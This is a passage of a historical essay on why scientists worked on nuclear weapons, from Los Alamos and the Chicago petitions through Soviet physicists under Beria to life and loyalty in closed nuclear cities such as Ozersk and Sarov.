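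About twenty people met to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer dominated the discussion. He said that delegates would soon gather in San Francisco to found the United Nations, and that they would design the peace badly if they didn't know atomic bombs were possible. The scientists also suspected that the military would try to keep an undemonstrated bomb secret after the war. They agreed that they should build the bomb and demonstrate it, if only for the sake of a lasting peace.

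Wilson later called this a "rationalization", and the dates support him. The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April and the delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, but the first test was not until 16 July. The new reason for hurrying had expired before the bomb was ready, and the group still carried on. We would expect to see this if people became committed by small steps. But the meeting also shows that some people at Los Alamos did think about the question, and that the director, whom they admired, answered it for them.

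### Why organized dissent began in Chicago

Dissent was much better organized at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, which had developed the reactors for making plutonium. By late 1944 its scientists had solved most of their main problems. Byers writes that the pace of work eased and people began to discuss what nuclear energy would mean after the war.

At Los Alamos, by contrast, the work got harder just as the German threat was fading, and people had less time to think about anything else. In 1944 physicists there found that too many plutonium atoms split on their own. In a bomb that fired one piece of plutonium into another, the stray neutrons would start the chain reaction too early, and the bomb would fizzle. The laboratory needed a faster method, implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, and Oppenheimer reorganized the staff around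 it that August. In *A Reluctant Division Leader*, Wilson remembers shouting "No! No! No! I won't do it!" when Oppenheimer asked him to run one of the new divisions, but he ended up running it.

The Los Alamos scientists were also still waiting to see the bomb tested. The Chicago scientists had already completed their big experiment in December 1942, when the first reactor ran. If curiosity kept people quiet until the test, it had less effect in Chicago.

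Security does not explain the difference well. The Army ordered the Chicago scientists to meet only in twos and threes, but they held seminars anyway. John Simpson, one of the younger physicists, did not know that senior colleagues were discussing the same questions. Los Alamos, by contrast, had a weekly colloquium. Its scientists could also learn what their Chicago colleagues were discussing, because Wilson traveled to Chicago about once a month as a courier and was free to talk about the political discussions he had heard.

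The attitude of senior scientists probably mattered more. In Chicago, two of the most eminent, James Franck and Leo Szilard, led the dissent. Franck was a Nobel laureate who had left Germany after the Nazis took power. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had helped persuade Albert Einstein in 1939 to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

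In the spring of 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic energy. On 1 June it recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago work, had told his senior staff that the committee existed, though Byers doubts he told them what it would advise. Franck and six colleagues quickly wrote a report, dated 11 June.

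Their argument was mostly about American security. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) quotes their prediction that other countries might have atomic bombs within ten years. The United States would then be unusually vulnerable because so many of its people and factories were in a few cities, and it would need an international agreement to control the weapons. If it attacked Japan without warning, it would lose the trust needed for such an agreement and start an arms race, so they proposed showing the bomb first in an uninhabited place.

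Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where one of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town. Compton attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives that using the bomb would save. On 16 June a panel of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence advised that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the report, remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall". He recalled that you could write to Washington, or go and talk to somebody there, but you never got a reaction.

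Szilard's first petition to President Truman, printed in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked him not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. Szilard then softened it to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July and has 69 co-signers. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

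The signers explained themselves before Hiroshima, so the petition is valuable evidence that the German threat had been a real reason for their work and not one invented afterwards. They wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, that Germany's defeat had removed the danger, and that they therefore felt "impelled" to speak. They objected to using the bomb but did not stop working on it.

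Many of the petition's signers held junior posts, and at least a dozen worked in biology or health. Only two of the seven scientists who wrote the Franck Report signed the petition, Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson. Another 67 people signed at Oak Ridge. Gest recalls in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that scientists there had also been holding meetings about the politics of atomic energy. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima.

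Signing the petition may have hurt some scientists' careers. The National Archives hold two lists, apparently from late 1945 and late 1946, that sort the Chicago signers into "Important" and "Not Important". The lists also show when many signers' employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published the lists' details with the petition, concludes that officials probably used them to retaliate. His conclusion is an inference, but it makes the career fears Rotblat reported look reasonable.

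### The July poll

Compton also wanted to know what the rest of the laboratory thought, and Farrington Daniels, who ran it under him, organized a vote. According to JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's blog, there were about 250 scientists to ask. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes on five options:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way would most effectively bring a prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
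| 2. Give "a military demonstration in Japan", then another chance to surrender before "full use of the weapon" | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Hold an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then offer a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

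Almost half the voters chose option 2, a "military demonstration in Japan", but its meaning is unclear. It could mean an explosion over empty land or an attack on a naval base. At a stretch it could even mean Hiroshima, since Japan had a chance to surrender before the second bomb. The 69 people who chose it can be counted with option 1 to show that 61 percent supported using the bomb on Japan, or with options 3 and 4 to show that 83 percent preferred a demonstration.

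Some results hold however we read option 2. Only 15 percent chose to leave the matter to military judgment alone, and only 13 percent chose an option that ruled out military use. The other 72 percent would accept full use if Japan still refused to surrender. These figures are rough, because section chiefs chose whom to ask and Daniels did not poll the nearby Argonne Laboratory. Still, they suggest that most people in the laboratory had an opinion about the use of their work. Rotblat's harsh judgment may be truer of Los Alamos, where nobody took such a poll.

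The date of the poll is also in doubt. The published text of Daniels's memorandum gives "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. The bookseller's account puts the poll before the first test, which took place on 16 July. Thursday 12 July fits both the weekday and that account, so the 18 is probably a slip or a misreading of 12. If so, the scientists voted before anyone knew the bomb worked.

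### Theodore Hall

In Albert Hirschman's terms, Rotblat chose exit and the Chicago scientists chose voice. Theodore Hall, a Harvard physics graduate who came to Los Alamos at eighteen and worked on implosion experiments, did neither. In the autumn of 1944, while Rotblat was arranging to quit, Hall went to New York on leave and offered information to Soviet intelligence. He then passed on details of the implosion bomb while continuing to help build it.

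Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, notes that Groves's security forces listened to telephone calls and read the mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, after codebreakers had read Soviet cables that named him, but the government never charged him. The public learned of his spying only in the 1990s.

Hall then said that he had feared an American monopoly of atomic weapons, especially if a depression followed the war, and that the decision was his own. By this account, he shared Bohr's worry about the postwar world. Skeptics point to the left-wing politics he already held at Harvard and to a Soviet report of his first meeting in New York, in which he supposedly said that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a terrible thing.

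The Soviet report dates from the time, but the man who wrote it had good reason to make a new source sound loyal. Hall gave his own explanation half a century later, when he was defending himself. The two accounts are compatible, since someone who trusted the Soviet Union would find an American monopoly more alarming. The end of the German threat played little part in either account.

Like Hall, Bohr and the Franck group worried about what would happen if only one country had the bomb, but they took their proposals to governments, which could reject them. Hall secretly passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union, giving his own government no chance to object. His colleagues saw him as another young physicist who had stayed to finish the job.

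## Why did Soviet physicists build the bomb for Stalin?

Theodore Hall and the British physicist Klaus Fuchs passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet atomic project, which Lavrenty Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, took over at the end of 1944. Some of the physicists under Beria had been to prison, and others had lost relatives in the purges. They still worked hard and well, and many later said they did it to defend their country.

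### How the state found its scientists

In September 1942 Stalin ordered a small study of whether a uranium bomb was possible, and early in 1943 the government put the nuclear physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge. David Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Kurchatov was reluctant because he wanted to help win the war and doubted that a bomb could be ready in time. Recruiting was slow because other wartime work took priority. As late as May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only about 400 more staff for Kurchatov's laboratory.

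After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority. On 20 August 1945 he set up a Special Committee under Beria. Only two of its nine members, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were scientists. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the project. Most searched for uranium, mined it or put up buildings, and about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium.

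Andrei Sakharov, who became the main designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had some choice at first but none later. sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing* quotes his recollection that in 1946 and 1947 he twice turned down offers that would have taken him away from fundamental physics. In June 1948 his former supervisor, Igor Tamm, put him in a group working on the hydrogen bomb, and "nobody bothered to ask my consent". Beria personally proposed that he move to the weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov, which the physicists called the Installation. Sakharov could not refuse, and he moved there in March 1950.

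Holloway says that people could decline to join, though explaining why in public would have been dangerous. But in 1994 the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, an arms-control group founded by Manhattan Project veterans, reported a belief that other, unknown physicists had refused and gone to labor camps. We cannot check the claim because the newsletter named nobody, though a refuser who disappeared into a camp in the 1940s might well have left no trace. Sakharov's experience suggests that physicists could refuse quietly until the state decided it needed them in particular.

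Other specialists were captives. The Soviet Union took about 200 Germans to the USSR to work on uranium enrichment and related problems. According to the National Security Archive, one of them, Heinz Barwich, won a Stalin Prize for helping to produce enriched uranium and later defected to the West. The secret police also ran *sharashkas*, prison design bureaus in which convicted engineers and scientists worked in their own fields. The best known served the aircraft industry. Andrei Tupolev, arrested in 1937, designed a bomber in one of them and won his release in 1941.

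The atomic project had a similar laboratory at Sungul in the Urals, where the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky, a prisoner, studied the effects of radiation alongside German scientists. Life in a sharashka was far better than in an ordinary camp, and success could shorten a sentence. A prisoner with that choice would work hard whatever he thought of the bomb, so we can't infer his beliefs from how hard he worked. Most of the leading bomb physicists, however, were not prisoners, and their motives are harder to determine.

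### Dachas and death threats

Stalin wanted the physicists to live well. On 25 January 1946 he talked to Kurchatov for about an hour. In *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, Kurchatov (1946) recorded him as saying that Soviet scientists were too modest to notice how badly they lived. Stalin said that although the country had suffered greatly, it could still let several thousand people live well and several thousand more live "better than very well", with country houses and cars.

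The largest rewards came after the first successful test, in August 1949. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, a secret decree that October made Kurchatov and Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of the weapons laboratory, Heroes of Socialist Labor, one of the highest Soviet honors. It also gave them large sums of money, luxury cars, country houses, free schooling for their children and free public transport.

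The scientists told one another a story that Beria had based the awards on a list of punishments he had prepared in case the test failed. The men he would have shot became Heroes of Socialist Labor, and those he would have given the longest prison terms received the Order of Lenin. Nobody has found such a list, and Holloway doubts that it existed, but he thinks the story shows how the scientists understood their position.

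Beria treated the leading scientists politely but did not trust them. When a physicist showed him plutonium, Beria asked how he could know what it was. The physicist told him to feel that it was warm, and Beria said they could have heated it. After the 1949 test, he drove to see Mikhail Meshcheryakov, who had watched an American test in the Pacific in 1946, and asked whether this one had looked the same. Beria also kept a representative at every nuclear plant. One of them told Khariton over dinner that he received a great many letters denouncing Khariton but believed none of them.

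People the project could replace were in more danger. *Landau, Sakharov, and thermonuclear instabilities* describes what happened when a handwritten sheet with the dimensions of the first hydrogen bomb went missing from a mathematics institute in Moscow.

A ministry official questioned the institute's head of security for nearly an hour on a Saturday. The security head spent Sunday with his children, came to work early on Monday and shot himself, according to a passage from Sakharov that the 2019 blog post reprints.

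### Defense, fear and the pull of physics

Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) reports Holloway's conclusion that the participants thought their country could not protect itself without a bomb of its own. Germany's invasion had killed some 26 or 27 million Soviet people, and the United States had just destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's assistant, wrote that they thought only of finishing "before the American atom bomb fell on us". They also welcomed the chance to prove the worth of Soviet science. Holloway began interviewing veterans of the project in the late 1980s and later drew on archives as they opened.

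The physicists could sincerely fear the United States even if they overestimated the danger. The United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, and Holloway thinks that Stalin himself did not expect an attack soon. Few of the physicists could have known the size of the American arsenal or what Stalin expected. Hiroshima also made the moral question easier for them. In Holloway's view, they felt that the Americans bore the main responsibility because they had built the bomb first and used it.

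Holloway's witnesses had reasons to put patriotism first. They were survivors, most had received high honors, and they spoke just as the public was learning how much the first Soviet bomb owed to spies. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes a 1996 conference in Russia with more than 100 papers, almost all by participants or Russian historians. Such witnesses would rather remember defending their country than obeying Beria. But by then they could speak freely about Beria, and fear of him would have been a good excuse for building the bomb. Many described the fear and still said they had believed in the work.

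The physicists' conduct after 1953 is a better test of their motives. Stalin died that March, and his successors arrested Beria in June and later executed him. Anyone who had worked mainly out of fear now had a chance to leave, and some did. Tamm asked to return to Moscow after the first hydrogen bomb test in August. PBS's *Scientists and Mathematicians in the U.S.S.R* reports that he had kept a packed bag ready for the secret police since they executed his brother. But Khariton ran the weapons laboratory until 1992, and Sakharov stayed until the authorities removed him in 1968. Fear of Stalin and Beria cannot explain why these two men stayed so long, though by then they also had privileges and careers to lose.

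The test used for Los Alamos, whether people left once the rival dropped out, does not work for the Soviet physicists because their rival, the United States, never dropped out.

Sakharov's memoirs are unusually valuable because he wrote them as a dissident, with no wish to flatter the Soviet state. In a passage quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he wrote that he had no real choice about joining, but that "the total absorption, and the energy" were his own. One reason was the chance to do "superb physics" on the reaction that powers the stars. But he said he could easily have found another problem to enjoy, and that his main reason was an "inner certainty that this work was indispensable".

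That certainty did not bring Sakharov into the project. He had refused to join in 1946 and 1947, when only the United States had the bomb and the case for a Soviet one was strongest. He became convinced, or at least acted on his conviction, only after the state had assigned him. He partly recognized this when he wrote, about his grief at Stalin's death, that he had already given so much to the cause that he was creating "an illusory world" to justify himself. He also thought that everyone had been encouraged to concentrate on the work by high pay, honors and the nearby labor camp, whose prisoners he saw march past his windows every morning. The physicists wanted to be sure that the country's sacrifices had not been in vain.

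Sakharov also came to believe that the world was safer if more than one country had nuclear weapons. Late in life he wrote that the balance of terror might have helped to prevent a third world war, but that he was not at all sure. He added that the question had not even arisen in the early years, so he may have formed the strategic argument partly in hindsight. In "Patriotic Work", a review of the memoirs in the *London Review of Books*, Max Perutz complained that Sakharov never asked whether it was wise to give such weapons to leaders like Khrushchev and Brezhnev, even after he understood what they were.

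Curiosity probably mattered less to those who built the first Soviet atomic bomb. The chemist and historian Istvan Hargittai writes that most of them did not know about the espionage and simply received tasks to solve, which frustrated them because they could not use their own ideas. They had far more room to invent when they worked on the hydrogen bomb, so Sakharov's delight in the physics is a poor guide to how people felt in 1947.

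### The bomb as a shelter

Nuclear weapons work also protected physicists from the government they worked for. At a meeting in August 1948, Stalin's favorite agronomist, Trofim Lysenko, had genetics condemned as a false science, and biologists lost their posts. Officials then planned a similar meeting on physics for March 1949. Relativity and quantum mechanics were suspected of being "idealist", and several leading physicists, including Kapitsa and Lev Landau, expected to be attacked. The meeting never took place, and Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, thinks Kurchatov probably intervened. According to *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), The American Spectator's review of Holloway's book, Stalin canceled it and told Beria to "leave them in peace", and in the usual telling he added that they could always shoot the physicists later.

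The physicists learned to use this argument themselves. In June 1952 a navy newspaper printed an attack on "reactionary Einsteinism". That December, eleven physicists, including Tamm, Landau and Sakharov, wrote to Beria to defend relativity and quantum theory as the basis of atomic technology, and no purge followed.

Jewish physicists needed protection most, because from 1948 many Jews lost their jobs in Stalin's campaign against "cosmopolitans". Yakov Zeldovich, a Jewish theorist who did much of the work on both the atomic and hydrogen bombs, got into trouble in Moscow during these years and, according to Hargittai, found refuge at the weapons laboratory. Safety can explain why he was glad to be there, but it can't explain why he took up the subject, because he and Khariton had been calculating nuclear chain reactions since 1939.

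Landau said he did secret work for protection. In January 1953, when newspapers were accusing a group of mostly Jewish doctors of murder, he told a friend that he would do only pure science if it weren't for "Clause 5", the line in Soviet documents that recorded a person's ethnicity. He said secret work gave him some influence. The remark comes from a 1957 secret police file, published in an unverified translation in the Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017). The police drew on hidden microphones and on informers, who may have exaggerated. But Landau made the remark privately at the time, rather than to a historian decades later.

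The bomb project's protection had limits. Holloway says that Beria protected Jewish scientists only because they were useful. When the physicist Lev Altshuler got into trouble for defending genetics, Khariton had to ask Beria to leave him alone. Beria asked whether Khariton really needed him, and Khariton said yes. Siddiqi (2014) points out in *Stalin's scientists* that Jewish engineers outside the bomb project, such as the spacecraft designer Boris Chertok, also kept senior posts, because managers would set their prejudices aside for work that mattered to national security. He also warns that histories of this kind follow a small elite, while thousands of ordinary scientists may have had different experiences.

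### Kapitsa, Landau and Sakharov

Kapitsa was the most famous physicist to leave the project. He had spent thirteen years in Cambridge before the Soviet government stopped him from returning there in 1934 and gave him an institute in Moscow. He was used to writing to Stalin, and in 1938 he had defended Landau, whom the secret police had arrested. On 3 October 1945, less than two months after joining the Special Committee, he wrote to Stalin to complain that Beria did not respect scientists, and asked to leave. He wrote again on 25 November, comparing Beria to a conductor who held the baton but could not read the score.

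Kapitsa objected to Beria's management of the bomb project and to copying the American design when the Soviet Union might find a cheaper and quicker way. People in the West long believed that he had refused on moral grounds to build a bomb, but Holloway rejected this in a 1990 essay in The New York Review of Books, after Kapitsa's letters were published in Moscow. Kozhevnikov suspects that Kapitsa's resignation from the project was a bid for power. Kapitsa wanted one person in command and thought leaders should be chosen for their past achievements, an implied criticism of the less eminent Kurchatov. He also wanted administrators' orders to require a scientist's signature.

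Kapitsa's later conduct supports Holloway's main point. In the 1980s he told the American physicist Herbert York that his reasons had been neither moral nor political, and that he had known his country must have the bomb too. He is also unlikely to have objected to weapons, because while he was out of favor he worked on energy beams to shoot down aircraft and missiles, and tried to interest Soviet leaders in the beams.

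Stalin released Kapitsa from the bomb project in December 1945. According to Holloway, Beria later asked permission to arrest him, and Stalin replied, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." In August 1946 the government dismissed Kapitsa from his institute, officially because of faults in his method of producing oxygen. He retreated to his country house and did experiments there. His wife later said the two of them never went out alone, for fear of Beria. He got the institute back only in 1955. While he was away, the institute's theorists did calculations for the atomic and hydrogen bombs.

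Landau led those theorists. He had spent a year in prison, called himself "an educated slave" and, according to the police file, was determined in 1952 to do as little weapons work as possible. He said that a sensible person should stay away from such work but must be very careful about how he refused. Still, the work he did was excellent. His group did the hydrogen bomb calculations by hand, a problem that the Americans had put off until they had computers, and he received a Stalin Prize for each bomb. An archival study, *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2008), confirms that his contribution was important. Coerced people are said to do only what their overseers can check, which here was almost everything that mattered, because a wrong calculation might ruin the test.

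Landau stopped doing secret work after Stalin's death. In March 1955 the official in charge of the nuclear industry invited him to resume it. Landau politely talked him out of the idea and agreed only to discuss such problems from time to time. "In reality, of course, there will be no talks", he told an acquaintance, who reported it to the police. Landau suffered no serious punishment, though the authorities would not let him travel abroad.

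Sakharov began to object while he was still designing bombs. A test in November 1955 killed a soldier and a small girl. At dinner that evening, he proposed a toast to bombs that would explode over test sites and never over cities. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who had commanded the test, answered with a dirty joke. Sakharov wrote that he felt as if someone had lashed him with a whip. He took the joke to mean that scientists should build the weapons and leave their use to others.

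Two years later Kurchatov asked Sakharov for an article denouncing the American plan for a "clean" bomb, one that would produce less fallout. Sakharov calculated that even a clean one-megaton explosion would cause 6,600 deaths around the world over 8,000 years, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He opposed new Soviet tests in 1958. In July 1961 he handed Khrushchev a note arguing against resuming tests, and Khrushchev told him in front of his colleagues to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov obeyed, and that autumn his team tested the largest bomb ever exploded, though he had halved its power to reduce the fallout.

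The three men met different fates partly because they acted at different times. Kapitsa challenged Beria when Beria was near the height of his power, while Landau waited until he was dead. It also mattered how much the project needed them. In 1948, with Stalin still alive, Sakharov refused to join the Communist Party and told a secret police general that he condemned the mass arrests. Nothing happened to him, because the hydrogen bomb group needed him. Beria could do without Kapitsa, since Kurchatov was already running the project and spies had supplied a design for the first bomb.

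How each man objected also mattered. Landau never asked anyone to change anything, so officials could let him go without admitting that he had a point. Kapitsa attacked the man in charge and asked for more power for scientists. Officials tolerated Sakharov for ten years while he raised his objections with them in private and kept delivering bombs. In 1968 he let an essay on peace and intellectual freedom appear abroad, and they removed him from secret work within months. In 1980, after he criticized the invasion of Afghanistan, they exiled him to the city of Gorky.

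Kapitsa, by then 86, wrote to the head of the KGB on Sakharov's behalf. He argued, much as he had for Landau in 1938, that the country should not treat so talented a man like anyone else, but he did not argue that Sakharov had a right to speak.

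## What keeps people in closed cities and weapons laboratories for whole careers?

The Soviet closed cities kept growing for decades after Stalin and Beria died, and many scientists besides Sakharov and Khariton stayed in them. Many scientists at the American laboratory at Livermore also spent their whole careers on nuclear weapons, although they could resign at any time.

### The bargain in Ozersk

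Ozersk, in the southern Urals, grew up around Mayak, the plant that made plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. The state code-named it City 40 and left its residents out of the census. *Atomized urbanism* (Siddiqi, 2021) argues that the closed cities took their isolation and evasive language from the Gulag, the Soviet system of labor camps. Prisoners did much of the building, yet within a few years people thought themselves lucky to live there.

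The historian Kate Brown tries to explain why people stay in *Plutopia* (2013), which compares Ozersk with Richland, the Washington State town that housed workers from the Hanford plutonium plant. In an interview with Carnegie Council, she said managers in both countries first used soldiers, prisoners and single migrant workers, who drank and fought. The managers did not want such men running a plutonium plant. They thought parents with children to support would be more obedient, so they set out to attract working-class families by offering them a very good life.

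Workers in Ozersk earned about 30 percent more than others in the region. They had good housing, their shops were stocked like those of the leadership in Moscow, and some of their children's teachers had doctorates. Brown argues that in return residents gave up "their civil and biological rights for consumer rights". She uses "biological rights" to mean the right to live and eat without exposure to toxic substances. Each plant released two to four times as much radioactive material as the Chernobyl accident, mostly during normal operation over about forty years.

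Residents could agree to this exchange only as far as they understood it. When the interviewer asked whether workers knew the risks, Brown answered "Yes and no." Soviet managers compared the plant to a battlefront, where some people would die. But the Wilson Center's *Plutopia*, a summary of Brown's 2013 talk, reports that doctors in both towns told residents they were healthier than the national average. This was poor evidence of safety, because most residents were young, well fed and well cared for.

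The permanent workers were safer than some others. If their badges showed too high a dose, managers moved them to cleaner jobs and gave the dirty work to soldiers, prisoners or temporary laborers, who later left, so any later illness appeared elsewhere. Mayak also dumped waste into the Techa River, whose water 28,000 people downstream used for drinking, washing and farming. Much of the harm therefore fell on people who never got Ozersk's apartments or well-stocked shops, which made it less visible to the city's residents.

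### Richland and the vote to keep the fence

The federal government owned Richland and a corporation ran it. Residents could not elect a local government or own their homes, and the company chose which shops could open and set their prices. Visiting journalists asked whether this was fascism or socialism. But the Wilson Center reports that one resident told Brown his father could not have given the family such a good life in any other town.

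People in the Soviet closed cities needed official permission to move away, whereas a worker in Richland could give notice and leave. Families in Richland were content with a similar bargain, so fear may not explain the contentment in Ozersk. Both towns also restricted who could share in this bargain. Richland had no Black residents until 1951, and Mayak did not hire Bashkirs and Tatars, the region's Muslim minorities. Residents could see from neighboring towns how much they would lose if dismissed.

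After the Soviet Union collapsed, the residents of Ozersk voted to keep their fence and guards. By then they could have asked for an open city, so the vote is better evidence of what they wanted than anything they said under Soviet rule. But it doesn't show why they wanted the fence. Closed cities received a subsidy to compensate for residents' restricted movement, and a fence kept out burglars as well as spies, so someone could have voted for it out of pride, for the money or for safety.

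Pride is one reason people stay. The Guardian's *The graveyard of the Earth* (2016) describes a pleasant city of lakes and tree-lined streets whose residents know that their water is contaminated and that their children may be sick. It reports that most do not want to leave and that they think of themselves as Russia's "chosen ones".

openDemocracy's *Behind the wire* describes something similar in Lesnoy, a closed city that makes nuclear warheads. People told the reporter that small children walked to school alone and that the streets were safe at night. A retired sports trainer said that the local authorities still gave residents free housing. The visit needed six weeks of negotiation and a promise to write nothing negative, so the people whom the reporter met may have been careful too. Nadezhda Kutepova, a human rights campaigner who spent most of her life in Ozersk, offered less flattering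 reasons why such cities stay closed. The state pays for the nuclear industry's security, officials profit from controlling who may enter, and residents have learned to fear change.

In *La fabrique de l'arme nucléaire dans la guerre froide*, a 2026 review of the French edition of Brown's book, Coumel admires the book but notes that only two of its roughly twenty archives are in Russia, and that researchers cannot enter Ozersk. The sources are thinnest for the last decades of Soviet rule, when the city was at its most comfortable. For those decades, Brown relies heavily on interviews, in which men remember a happy life and women remember their husbands' drinking. Coumel also thinks Brown sometimes claims too much, as when she links construction delays at Ozersk to Beria's fall without proof.

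A record from the regional archives, quoted by Coumel, supports her main point without relying on anyone's memory. A speaker at an official meeting in a closed city in the early 1960s said that their city was on no map but that many people envied their living conditions. An official had reasons to boast, but the remark shows that residents were already comparing themselves with outsiders while the Soviet system was still secure.

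### Scientists had other places to go

Most people in Ozersk were not scientists. Brown (2010) writes in *The Forsaken* that a plutonium plant is a factory and employs thousands of people to push carts, fix pipes, scrub floors and guard doors. For a family from a poor village or a mining town, a job there could be by far the best available, so Brown's bargain explains these workers' behavior well.

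Physicists at Sarov and Snezhinsk, the two closed cities where the Soviet Union designed its warheads, had the same privileges as other residents, but those privileges explain less about why the physicists stayed. *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov 2001) reports that free housing, higher pay and a better choice of food helped the closed cities attract top graduates from the country's best universities. But these graduates could have had good careers elsewhere, so they gave up more than a plumber did when they accepted secrecy and a ban on foreign travel.

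Graduates were not entirely free to choose their first jobs in the Russian weapons complex. Bukharin (1999) explains in *Stewards and Custodians*, a study of staffing there, that the nuclear facilities sent the Ministry of Education a list each year of the specialists they needed. A graduate's first job at Sarov may therefore reflect the ministry's needs more than the graduate's wishes, but staying for thirty years is better evidence of what the graduate wanted.

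The Soviet Union could also offer scientists intellectual freedom, which was the great attraction of Akademgorodok, an academic town built in a Siberian forest clearing in 1957. The town had no fence, and foreigners could visit. The American science official Glenn Schweitzer first went in 1964 (Schweitzer 2000, *Swords into Market Shares*). The town was more than two thousand miles from Moscow, and geneticists could work there while Trofim Lysenko's followers still controlled much of Soviet biology. Residents debated politics and philosophy in a club called Under the Integral. At a festival there in 1968, the songwriter Alexander Galich performed songs that no Soviet radio station would broadcast.

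The freedom had limits. That same year, 46 people in Akademgorodok signed a letter protesting the trial of a group of dissidents. The authorities punished many of the signers, and the club closed. The town also had other attractions. Its apartments and food were better than in most Soviet cities, and young researchers could rise quickly in its new institutes. Still, scientists who cared most about open discussion could go there, so those who stayed in Sarov had other reasons for staying.

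### What happened when the pay collapsed

In the 1990s the closed cities lost most of what had made them comfortable. *The Closed Nuclear Cities*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that federal funding fell steeply and almost no other money was available. Tikhonov writes that nuclear specialists could go months without pay. In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of the weapons institute at Snezhinsk, shot himself after months of being unable to pay his staff.

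People seem to have stayed in the closed cities for more than good pay and full shops. Tikhonov surveyed specialists in five nuclear cities, including Sarov and Snezhinsk. More than 62 percent of employees earned under $50 a month, 58 percent of the specialists had taken second jobs, and 89 percent said their living conditions had got worse since 1992. Yet only 14 percent said they would like to work outside Russia.

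In the missile cities Tikhonov studied, 25 percent wanted to emigrate and 21 percent said they would work in another country's military complex. Most missile cities were in or near open towns and had fewer restrictions than the nuclear cities. People in the nuclear cities may have been more attached to their homes, or more cautious about telling a stranger they wanted to leave. Anyone who knew warhead designs also had reason to doubt the state would let them go.

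Many people stayed because they had no good alternative. At the Sarov institute, about a fifth of the staff had passed retirement age, and Bukharin reports that most such workers kept their jobs because pensions were small and irregular. Younger specialists had better prospects outside and left for jobs in banks, services and manufacturing. Their reasons included low pay, poor housing, the falling prestige of weapons work and the lack of a future in it. One warhead factory in Sarov lost about 30 percent of its workforce in a few years.

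Bukharin gives the ages of researchers at the two design institutes:

| Institute and year | Under 30 | 30 to 50 | Over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarov, 1985 | 10.4% | 69.5% | 20.1% |
| Sarov, 1990 | 5.2% | 67.1% | 27.7% |
| Sarov, 1994 | 0.8% | 64.7% | 34.5% |
| Snezhinsk, 1985 | 3.6% | 67.1% | 29.3% |
| Snezhinsk, 1990 | 2.6% | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| Snezhinsk, 1994 | 1.3% | 44.0% | 54.7% |

By 1994 hardly anyone under 30 worked at either institute. The share of researchers under 30 at Sarov had already halved by 1990, before the Soviet Union broke up. The decline mostly reflects trouble recruiting young researchers rather than keeping them. Few people applied, and managers who had to cut staff did not want to push out pensioners to make room for new recruits. When an institute stops hiring, its share of young staff falls as people age, even if nobody resigns.

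Akademgorodok also struggled. The Moscow Times (2015) reports that some of its scientists sold goods at the market or grew vegetables to get through the winter, and that young men left for better-paid work. One scientist who had graduated about ten years earlier said that at best a fifth of graduates had stayed in research. The town had lost its funding, and its freedom of speech no longer set it apart, because by the 1990s Russians could speak freely almost anywhere.

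The West's greatest fear was that weapons scientists would sell what they knew. The only known attempt by a large group came in 1992, when the authorities took missile experts from the city of Miass off a plane bound for North Korea. Schweitzer wrote in 2000 that few weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories. In Dawn's *Leftover nuclear nightmares* (2001), the defense analyst Alexander Pikayev said that many had left the closed cities for the West.

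Loyalty probably explains some of this restraint, and border controls and Western aid explain some of it too. A scientist who faxed drawings abroad might also never have been caught. Not everyone saw selling their skills as a moral problem. One specialist told Tikhonov's researchers that getting paid was what mattered, since "I will be working, not robbing or killing."

### Would they have worked for a hostile state?

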